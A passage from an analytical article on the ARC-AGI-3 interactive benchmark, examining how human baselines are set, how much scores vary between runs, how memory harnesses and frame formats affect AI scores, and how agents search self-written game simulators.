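A rule that requires two successes can also let through games that are too hard for most people. Suppose anyone who tries a certain game has a 10% chance of finishing it. A panel of ten will include at least two finishers 26% of the time, so with 414 candidates, some games like this could easily have passed. The previous benchmark used a similar rule. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that many of that benchmark's puzzles required a kind of luck, because a competent person might solve them only after some idiosyncratic experience or idea. The post points out that more than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers.

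The data also put a limit on the average human score. For each game, ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten best players completed, so the list is complete for the five games with exactly ten plays. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If every tester had played at baseline efficiency or better, the averages would have been:

| Game | Players who finished, of 10 | Highest possible average score |
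|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 | 44% |

The mean of these limits is 67%. The average over all the public games is probably lower, because people finished these five games more often than the rest. So the top of momom2's 40–80% estimate for the average human looks too high.

### The player in the middle

Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 90 actions. The baseline is the middle count, 30. If the slowest player had given up, the baseline would still be 30, because with an even number of players ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, which it calls the upper median. The average would have dropped from about 40 to about 28.

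Only people who complete a level count toward its baseline. In r11l, all ten testers completed every level, so the baseline is always the sixth-best result of ten. In bp35, only two of 14 testers completed the ninth and last level, and the baseline there is the action count of whichever one used more actions. An agent that scores 100% has therefore matched an ordinary tester on a level of r11l, but one of the two most successful testers on the last level of bp35.

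Counting only the players who finished a level is practical. If ARC Prize also included those who failed, ranking them below the finishers, the median player on the last level of bp35 would be someone who never completed it, and there would be no action count to compare an agent with. The same would happen on the last level of 18 other public games. But counting only finishers makes the baseline more demanding on hard levels than "median human" suggests.

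### The lucky choice

After people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, ARC Prize reported a "luck factor" in at least one level of one game, which it did not name. Players had to make an early choice before they could determine the best route, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish the level in the minimum number of actions.

The original rule made this worse. The Decoder reported at launch that ARC Prize used the second-best player as the baseline, to keep outliers from setting the standard. But if several testers make the lucky choice, the second-best player will be one of them too.

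For example, suppose a level starts with four identical-looking corridors. One leads to the exit in 20 actions, while a player who enters any of the others needs 40. Ten equally skilled people complete the level, each choosing a corridor at random. There is a 76% chance that at least two choose the short one, so the second-best count is usually 20. An equally skilled agent then has a 25% chance of scoring 100% and a 75% chance of scoring 25%. If the baseline were the median instead, it would be 20 only if at least six testers chose the short corridor, which happens 2% of the time.

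The table also covers a level with only two corridors. The scores average over all possible panels and over the agent's own luck:

| | Four corridors | Two corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second-best tester was lucky | 76% | 99% |
| Chance that the median tester was lucky | 2% | 38% |
| Agent's average level score, old rule | 57% | 63% |
| Agent's average level score, present rule | 103% | 91% |

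The median works very well when few players are lucky. When about half of them are, the baseline can be either 20 or 40 actions, depending on who happened to be on the panel. Because the formula squares efficiency, an agent that takes 40 actions scores 25% against a baseline of 20 and 100% against a baseline of 40.

### What the revision changed

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize adopted the median and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI.

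Half a point seems too small a gain for the human players. If the median player on a level took only 10% more actions than the second-best player, the median player's score would have risen from 83% to 100%. The figure makes more sense for AI models, which had almost nothing to gain because they completed so few levels. But their published scores don't show a clear effect. Between The Decoder's report in March and the paper's April version, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more generous formula can't lower the score of the same playthrough, so something else must also have changed.

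The effect is also hard to isolate because ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compares the published baselines before and after. Their total rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. But the baselines for ka59 and su15 fell, which the new rule could not have caused if the players and the game had stayed the same. The total for vc33 stayed at 447, even though six people finished the game and the new rule should have moved the baseline from the second-best of them to the fourth-best.

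The new rule also gives no extra protection against luck on levels that only two or three people finish, because the upper median is then the second-best player, just as before. These include some of the levels that count most toward a game's score. In su15, only three people got past level 4, and levels 5 to 9 account for 78% of the game's score. In sp80, three people completed level 5 and two completed level 6, and those two levels account for 52% of that game's score.

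### One run is still one run

A steadier human baseline depends less on luck, but the agent's own score can still vary between runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports ten runs of the same agent on the same 20 public games. The overall score averaged 48.5% and ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%. The standard deviation on a typical game was about 19 points. Averaging over 20 games reduces this to about four points, and averaging over the 55 semi-private games would reduce it to about 2.5 if those games varied as much.

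Scores on single games can vary far more. The agent in *Workspace Optimization* played twice with identical settings and scored 48% and then 89% on r11l, and 94% and then 48% on sb26. Its first r11l score, 47.62%, is exactly the maximum for completing four of six levels, so the agent probably got stuck on the fifth. Every human tester finished that game. One agent that Rodionov tested scored 4.8% on r11l with one combination of model and reasoning effort, and 47.6%, 85.9% and 100% with three others. Rodionov ran each combination once and notes that a single playthrough can't show how much of such a difference is due to chance.

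Some of this variation comes from the language models rather than from hidden information in the games. The models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may form a good hypothesis in one run and miss it in the next. Whatever the cause, a difference of two or three points between agents means little if each has played only once. Scores vary less near the top of the scale, because an agent that uses far fewer actions than the baseline on nearly every level can take a few extra without losing much. Han and colleagues' agent, for example, scored 99.0%, 98.9% and 99.2% in three runs.

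### How much exploration is unavoidable?

Even an ideal player needs some actions to learn a new game. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates how many by subtracting the length of the shortest known solution from the length of the best first run. If the shortest known solution to a level takes 20 actions, the best first run 28 and the baseline 45, then learning takes an estimated eight actions. The remaining 17 actions in the baseline are a mixture of slower learning, mistakes and bad luck.

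The eight actions are an estimate for the luckiest or most skilful player on that level. The paper takes the best result on each level separately, so the best results may come from many different people. Luck matters more in a larger panel. In the blind version of the 64-button level, a player who knew the answer would need one press. The luckiest of ten testers would need about six, and the luckiest of 54 fewer than two, while the median would stay at about 33. The estimated number of extra presses needed to explore would therefore fall from about five to less than one simply because more people had played.

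The best first run is therefore a poor guide to how much exploration an agent should need on levels that require a lot of guessing. It is more useful on levels where players can work out the rules, because many people will explore those efficiently without luck.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large average difference over so many levels, so about half of the actions in a typical baseline must be avoidable, even for a player new to the game.

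momom2 complains that the baseline is close to the optimum on some levels and far from it on others, so the same score can represent very different play. A benchmark could address this by publishing both comparisons. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games that also uses RHAE, stores the optimal number of steps for every level and reports efficiency against that as well. This would show how much room for improvement the human baseline leaves, though a comparison with the optimum treats all exploration as waste.

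### Is the comparison with people fair?

The testers had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for finishing a game, whether it took 100 moves or 1,000, and the session lasted only 90 minutes. Trying a move could therefore make more sense than stopping to think, whereas an agent's thinking time doesn't affect its score. Some agents are also told to be efficient. The prompt that Han and colleagues used asks for "as few game actions as possible". The official test is fairer in this respect, because its prompt tells the model only that its goal is to win, and ARC Prize says people received the same prompt. The difference in time pressure remains, and a study that paid people for using fewer actions would show how much of the AI advantage it explains.

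The testers may not represent people in general either. They all came to a test centre in one city, and ARC Prize calls each group of about ten "a small uncontrolled panel". It did not select them for skill at puzzles, though, and they varied in age, education and occupation. The sample hardly matters for the claim that humans can solve the games, because two successful players are enough to prove it. It matters more for the claim that an AI model is more efficient than a typical person. Leaving out low-effort sessions and people who failed a level probably makes the baseline harder to beat, while the time pressure makes it easier. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

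People also see the game as a picture, while the official test gives models a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format can't be what holds models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on the game tr87 through the same interface once it had the Duke University harness. But the format could still hold models back in other games. Han and colleagues replaced the text with images and reached 47.3% on the public games before adding the rest of their system. They take this as evidence that images help, and suggest that they do so partly by shortening the input, since a frame takes about 308 tokens (the units in which models process input) as an image and about 4,000 as text.

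## How much does a score depend on what the agent can remember and see?

ARC Prize reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two official harnesses and 70.3% with the other. The model faced the same kind of game and had the same actions with both, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking and play it could still use.

### When the frame is not enough

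Memory matters most when state is hidden, because the agent's record of earlier turns is its only source for what the current frame doesn't show. If the agent loses that record, it has to use more actions to rediscover the same information.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a complete record helps. Their harness adds every frame, action and result to a text file, which the model can search by writing code. The comparison agent had the same coding tools but no log, so it had to rely on its own notes and whatever was still in its context window (the text a model can process at once). Both agents used GPT-5.5 and could take at most 500 actions per game. Over five runs on the 25 public games, the agent with the log scored 41.2% on average, and the agent without it scored 24.0%.

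The log helped far more in some games than in others. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, it raised the average from 34.2% to 100%. In sb26 and cd82, where the frame shows most of what the player needs, both agents did well and the log added little. Fox and colleagues conclude that a log is most useful when the current board doesn't determine how the game will behave. That description fits both hidden state and rules the player hasn't worked out yet, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Game length may also matter. The winning runs in sb26 and cd82 were the shortest, with medians of 157 and 213 actions for the agent with the log, so the agent had less to remember.

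A log is of little use if the agent can't find anything in it. An agent that could only read the log, without searching it or running code, scored 23.1%, no better than the agent without a log. A search tool raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%, though Python also helps with planning, so memory may not account for the whole gain. Notes mattered much less to an agent that had the log. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agents' own files before every turn, the agent with the log lost half a point and the agent without it lost four. An agent with a complete log doesn't have to guess in advance which details will matter later.

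The log's advantage grew as the history got longer in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed, and the log carried over between games. The score is the estimated chance that a human who got equally far would win. With GPT-5.6, the log helped only modestly in the first game, but after five games the best score so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

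### The two official harnesses

ARC Prize tests models with a Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that each company has built for its own models. With the Standard harness, a turn has four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the current frame as text, along with the notes the model has kept.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply with its next action and anything it wants to remember.
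3. The harness looks for the action in the reply. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the documentation for the software, explains that a click needs two coordinates from 0 to 63, and that the harness asks again if a structured reply is invalid.
4. The harness submits the action and carries the notes over to the next turn. The private reasoning is lost.

The Provider Adapter changes the last step by preserving the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so the model can build on it in the next turn. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter compacts it by replacing older material with a summary. Neither harness gives the model tools such as code execution by default.

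Suppose the model turns on a switch on move 6 and the switch then scrolls out of view. With the Standard harness, the model will still have this information on move 60 only if it made a note and kept it. With the Provider Adapter, the information can still be available even if the model didn't identify the switch as important on move 6, unless the summary left it out.

Good notes can make up for much of the difference. ARC Prize quotes a note that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". P is the player's position, and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. A frame may not show facts like these.

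The official harness in use in July 2026 made remembering even harder by dropping the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A frame has 4,096 cells, so there was room for 42 frames at most. The human baselines for the public games average 56 actions per level, so even a model that needed no more actions than that would have lost the opening moves of an average-length level before finishing it. The model also lost any notes in the dropped messages unless it had copied them into newer ones.

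### From below 1% to 100%

These are the main official scores since the launch. The harness changed during the year, so the scores in the third column weren't all measured under the same conditions.

| Reported | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | – |
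| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November–December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that such results would matter little once models had better memory.

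OpenAI's answer was that much of the problem lay in the harness. Its researchers had noticed that the model's private reasoning disappeared after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes: they retained the reasoning, and they replaced the dropping of old messages with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much output. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

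The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores almost certainly come from different games, because OpenAI used the public set and ARC Prize's official leaderboard reports only semi-private scores. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have gone from 7.8% to about 22%, still below Opus 5's score.

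It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness, which fits the description in *ARC-AGI-3*.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. These are its scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars:

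| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

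The model did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" means the model does no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve in that run, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from how the adapter keeps the record of play.

Oddly, the model's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason in private does its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn. At low effort, the model would do some of that reasoning in private, and it would be lost before the next turn. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and each figure comes from a single run.

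The Provider Adapter scores are close together partly because they are near the maximum score. Reasoning effort may still affect how well the model plays, because the caps on the score hide any improvement beyond a certain point. The difference between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort is probably chance.

With the adapter, the model also used 49% fewer tokens on games it solved with both harnesses at the same effort. Across all runs, the model was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

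Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these scores come from different tests, because Sol's is from the official harness without the adapter. The harness did make a large difference to Astra's score, but the article's title goes too far, because the model also made a large difference. Without the adapter, Astra still scored 62.7%, which is 55 points more than Sol. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction, it reached only 38.3% on the public games.

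### The latest results

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize's results, released on 4 December, confirm this for the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

The choice of harness changes how far apart the models seem to be. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the Standard harness, but only 2.5 points ahead when each uses its own company's adapter. With the adapters, both models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly measure a difference between them.

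Scores also rose in the official competition, where agents have to run offline on a single graphics processor. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, up from 1.21% at the first milestone. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### Which harness is fair?

At the launch, ARC Prize refused to use any specialised harness for its official scores. It wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not the human ingenuity in the software around it. It also argued that a truly general system wouldn't need help tailored to each new task.

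OpenAI objected that the official harness was not neutral. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and most users never encounter.

François Chollet largely accepted this. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify because OpenAI developed them for long tasks in general. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

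The earlier scores may also have come from unequal test conditions. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the interface accounted for some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July.

Chollet's distinction is harder to apply to PRO-LONG. Its prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for one of Rodionov's agents, and the same method works in NetHack, which suggests that it is a general memory aid. But Fox's team developed it while working on ARC-AGI-3, and the harness gives the model a code interpreter, which the official test doesn't. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from such harnesses will be built into the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning was. Any rule that allows standard product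 features would then allow those ideas too.

The comparison with people favours the Provider Adapter in one respect. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning between moves. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a disadvantage that no tester faced.

The best argument for the Standard harness is that choosing what to remember is a skill. Before the launch, ARC Prize listed "memory compression (distilling past states into future decisions)" among the things an interactive test should reveal. The Standard harness tests this directly, and in the same way for every company. But it makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model may explore a game well and then fail because it didn't keep a note it needed. The Provider Adapter therefore better measures how efficiently a model explores, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models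 from different companies.

### What the Duke harness showed

The Duke researchers' first harness let a model use Python to search and process its history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Later results from the same team suggest that the failure on bp35 had more to do with the model. PRO-LONG averaged 97.4% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions per game, counting the better of up to two runs for each game. To reach that average, it must have scored at least 35% on bp35, even if it scored 100% on every other game.

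This is what one would expect if memory is necessary but not sufficient. bp35 shows only part of a large map, so a player benefits from remembering the parts it has seen. But the player has to reach parts worth remembering before a log of them can help.

ARC Prize also cites the tr87 result as evidence that models have no trouble perceiving frames sent as text. But the harness let the model run code, and a short program can find every object in a grid of numbers without error. The result shows that the text contains the necessary information, but not that a model can extract it by reading.

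### Is perception the bottleneck?

Banwait argues that it is. In a small experiment in October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with four versions of the same information:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| A grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of the objects | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

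The human baseline is about ten. The difference between the first two rows is huge and hard to explain except by the format. But the test covers only one easy level, and Banwait describes it as a single trial, which is odd because two of the results are ranges.

In a second test, on a harder level of ls20, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. When Banwait added a briefing on what the objects were and how the game worked, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan but had misperceived the scene. But the briefing also gave away the rules, which players are supposed to discover, so a person who had read it would also have finished quickly.

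Banwait then built software that writes a briefing automatically. The briefing lists facts that a program can compute from the grid, such as which objects the player can reach, and guesses about what each object is for, along with a one-move test for each guess. Banwait compared ways of presenting a frame by scoring them on the opening frames of ls20 and r11l, with points for identifying things such as the player, the goal and a winning plan. A plain text description of the grid scored 3 out of 28, and the automatic briefing scored 25.

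Banwait knew which presentation was which when scoring, and had developed the software on these two games. On 23 other games, the software converted every picture to a grid without error, but many of its guesses about what things did were wrong. It identified the player correctly in 6 of 14 games, and only 7 of the 29 objects it expected to respond to a click did so.

The most direct evidence comes from two full runs on the public games with a small open model, in which the agent scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. Scores vary so much between runs that this four-point difference could easily be chance. On the hidden competition games, the agent's best score rose from 6.06 to 10.98 when Banwait gave it a permanent store for its goals, plans and findings. It rose again to 16.53 when he added the perception software, but that version also changed how the agent stored and discarded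 its memories. Banwait's results are therefore about as good evidence for the importance of memory as for that of perception.

Banwait also blames "perceptual misinduction" for the points the agent lost on levels it never finished, which make up 72% of the points lost in the run without the briefing. Banwait defines the term as a wrong belief about what an object is or does, so a misunderstood rule counts as a failure of perception even if the agent saw every object correctly.

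GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the official test, which presents frames as text, without any tools for analysing them. This shows that text isn't an insurmountable obstacle and that the designers' claim has turned out to be right for the strongest models. It may not have been right for the models of March 2026, and may not be right for the small models in the competition. Han and colleagues reached 47.3% by replacing text with images, which suggests that the format mattered for some models.

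### Visible, but not to the agent

State shown on the screen is effectively hidden from an agent that can't read it. In ls20, an icon at the edge of the screen shows the shape the player is carrying. In the opening frame, it matches the shape in the exit but is twice as large and rotated 90 degrees. A person can see at a glance that the two are related. A model that reads the frame as rows of numbers may miss this, and would then have to learn by trial and error how the icon relates to the exit.

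The definition of hidden state can be extended to cover this. Let *o* be the frame and *g*(*o*) the information the agent extracts from it. If two different frames *o*₁ and *o*₂ give *g*(*o*₁) = *g*(*o*₂), the agent can't tell them apart, so state aliasing occurs inside the agent even though the full state was displayed. Forgetting has the same effect on histories, because an agent can't distinguish two pasts if it has forgotten the part where they differed.

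In the marked version of the 64-button game, where the right button matches the door, an agent that can't read the colours is effectively playing the blind version. ARC Prize would still compare it with the human count of one, so its expected score would be about 2.5%, the same as that of a program that doesn't reason.

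## Does the score miss search that the agent does in its own simulation?

Yes, because an agent can write a program that imitates the game, try thousands of moves in it, and submit only the sequence that works. RHAE counts that sequence and the moves the agent made to learn the rules, but not the search.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches in its own simulation of the game. On level 3 of ls20, its search expanded 2,496 nodes (points in the tree of possible moves) and found a 15-move solution. The same search in the real game would have taken at least 2,496 actions. The human baselines for ls20 average 111 actions per level. Measured against that average, an agent that took 2,496 actions would earn about 0.2% of the level's credit.

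### From recorded moves to a plan

Researchers call such a program an executable world model. Schema is a harness that gives a language model the tools to build one and use it, in a loop with six steps:

1. The agent makes some moves, and the harness records each move with the frames before and after it.
2. The agent writes a program that takes a frame and a move and predicts the next frame.
3. The harness replays the recorded moves through the program and lists every wrong prediction, so that the agent can revise the rules.
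4. The agent sets a target, and a search algorithm looks for moves that reach it in the program. The target can be a win or a position in which the agent wants to try something.
5. The harness submits the planned moves one at a time and compares each result with the prediction.
6. At the first wrong prediction, the harness discards the rest of the plan, and the agent repairs the program.

On level 3 of ls20, the program predicted that the key would stay orange after a certain move, but the key turned blue, so the program matched 138 of the 139 recorded moves. The agent added a rule for an object that changes the key's colour, and the new version matched all 139.

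### How a failed prediction reveals hidden state

In that example the program lacked a rule, but everything it needed to know about the position was on the screen. Hidden state calls for a different repair. In simplified notation, a Schema program computes

(next frame, *z*′) = P(*z*, frame, action)

where *z* is whatever the program remembers from earlier moves and *z*′ is its updated value.

In the lever-and-door game described earlier, pulling the lever unlocks the door without changing the picture. Suppose the agent pushes the door, pulls the lever, and pushes the door again. The first push does nothing and the second wins the game. Both pushes start from the same frame, so a program without memory must predict the same result for both and gets one wrong. To predict both correctly, the program needs a variable in *z* that starts as "locked" and changes when the agent pulls the lever.

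The failed prediction shows that a variable is missing, but not which one. The lever may have opened the door, but the record would also fit a door that opens on the second push. To tell which is right, the agent can pull the lever on the next level before it first pushes the door. If the door opens on that push, the lever was responsible, and the test took no extra actions.

Agents do make such repairs. In m0r0, the two-block maze game, an agent that Fox and colleagues tested added a variable for the state of a switch when later levels required it. Rodionov instructs one agent to suspect a missing mechanic or "latent state variable" if it has to patch a frame by hand to make a prediction match.

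An agent has to notice the failure in time. Level 2 of ls20 has refuelling stations that work only once. One version of Schema, without the check in step 5, assumed the stations were reusable and committed to a 43-move plan. After the first move, the program predicted that the station the player had just left would still be there, but the frame showed bare floor. The agent carried on for the other 42 moves, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

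Searching the program can't reveal a fact that the agent has never observed. In the blind version of the 64-button game, an agent could simulate everything except which button is right, so it would still have to press them one by one. The public games suggest that hidden state is still difficult for these agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Schema scored 100% on 21 of the 25 games. About 85% of the points it lost were in three games: bp35 (which hides most of its map), sc25 (which has a hidden countdown) and tn36 (where different states can look identical). The same three games had three of the four imperfect scores in two similar runs by Rodionov. But Schema had perfect scores on ls20 and tu93, which also have hidden state. Each of these results comes from a single run.

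### How much does the simulation help?

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the ordinary coding assistants of the same companies, which can also write and run programs but have none of Schema's special tools. These are the scores on the public games:

| Model | Coding assistant | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
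| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With Claude Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels with 57% of the human baseline's actions. It beat the baseline on 163 of them.

To find out which tools mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten public games with the largest human baselines, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game:

| Version | Score | What happened in one game |
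|---|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% | – |
| Text description instead of a program | 58.8% | 1,219 actions instead of 279 on level 5 of cn04 |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% | In ar25, a revision cut the share of past moves the program got right from 97.7% to 65.2% |
| No search tools | 59.2% | 233 actions instead of 65 on level 5 of ls20 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% | 42 moves after a failed prediction on level 2 of ls20 |

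Removing the check during a plan caused the largest loss. This check saves actions directly. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions in these games came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

The exact differences are uncertain. In the main comparison, the complete system averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the same model, 12 points more than in this test. The action limit can't explain much of that gap, because in the main comparison the agent never needed more than 956 actions to finish the levels it completed. If two runs of the complete system can differ by 12 points, the 10.6-point drop from removing the check against past moves could be chance. Chance is less likely to have produced all four drops.

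Rodionov's study gives less credit to the simulation. All four of its agents used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and could run Python. The text agent had to keep a written description of the game. The program agent also had to maintain a simulator, and the simplifying agent received regular prompts to make its simulator simpler. The checking agent had all of these requirements, and also had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, using ready-made tools. Each agent played the 25 public games once in each of four settings:

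| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplifying | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The checking agent did best every time, though once by only 0.6 points. Having to maintain a simulator without the checks made the agent worse in three of four settings. A better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the agent's design.

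In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an updated text agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baselines. The checking agent needed 7,758 actions but used more than three times as much compute by Rodionov's measure, which weights tokens by price. Rodionov concludes that a permanent simulator, simplification and exact checks are not necessary for this model to play the public games efficiently.

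The text agent may still have run simulations, since it could write a short script, search with it and throw it away. The experiment shows that an agent doesn't need to keep a simulator as a permanent file, but it doesn't measure how much search each agent did. Schema's tools for replay and search work on a program, so an agent with only a text description loses those tools as well as a way of taking notes. This may explain why the text version did so much worse in the Schema test.

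### Simulators that nobody asked for

The prompt of PRO-LONG, the harness with the searchable log, contains no instruction to write a world model, but agents often write one anyway. In m0r0, the agent with GPT-5.5 searched over the joint positions of the two blocks and found routes of more than 50 moves. In s5i5, an agent with Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed every logged move through its own simulator and compared the results, much as Schema's built-in check does.

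Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with two harnesses that require a simulator, under a limit of 500 actions per game. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% and an earlier agent by Rodionov scored 45.1%. With Claude models, PRO-LONG scored 82.1% and an earlier release of Schema scored 84.4%, counting the better of two runs for each. PRO-LONG used 5.8 and 4.2 times fewer tokens, weighted by price, in the two comparisons. A strong model can evidently decide when a simulator is worth writing.

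When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a new set of tools for each game. The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find its way, then combat_solver.py when it had to deal with fighting and patrol_solver.py to predict the patrols. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

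The small models in the 2026 competition also benefited from writing code, though not always from tools that people had written for them. According to ARC Prize, The Duck, Tufa Labs' winning agent at the first milestone, was the only one of the three prize-winners that played by writing and running Python. The other two looked at pictures of the board and chose moves directly. The Duck could view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that zooms in on one region. Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools made the agent worse, and credits the gains to pictures and better underlying models.

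Frieder's competition agent also writes code and saves reusable scripts. To run the agent's 176-billion-parameter language model on one graphics processor, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. One version switched after six hours to a model further trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to the combination of many such choices.

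### Did simulation give Astra its lead over people?

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize measured this on the run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could solve a game might need far more exploration than a person. It instead found a "more binary-like pattern" among frontier models, in which a model that understands a game generally plays about as efficiently as people and one that doesn't gets nowhere.

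ARC Prize's cutoff at five times the human count may exaggerate this pattern, because wins that take longer never appear in the data. But wins at two, three or four times the human count could appear, and Astra had few of them, since at least 96% of its levels were below the baseline.

Astra can't have got this result by searching a simulation written in code, because the official harnesses don't let a model run code. It could only simulate the game in its reasoning and notes. The notes that ARC Prize published are close to code. One plan for s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. The notes show that Astra planned several moves ahead, but not how many alternatives it considered, since ARC Prize can't see most of its reasoning.

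### Is free search a loophole?

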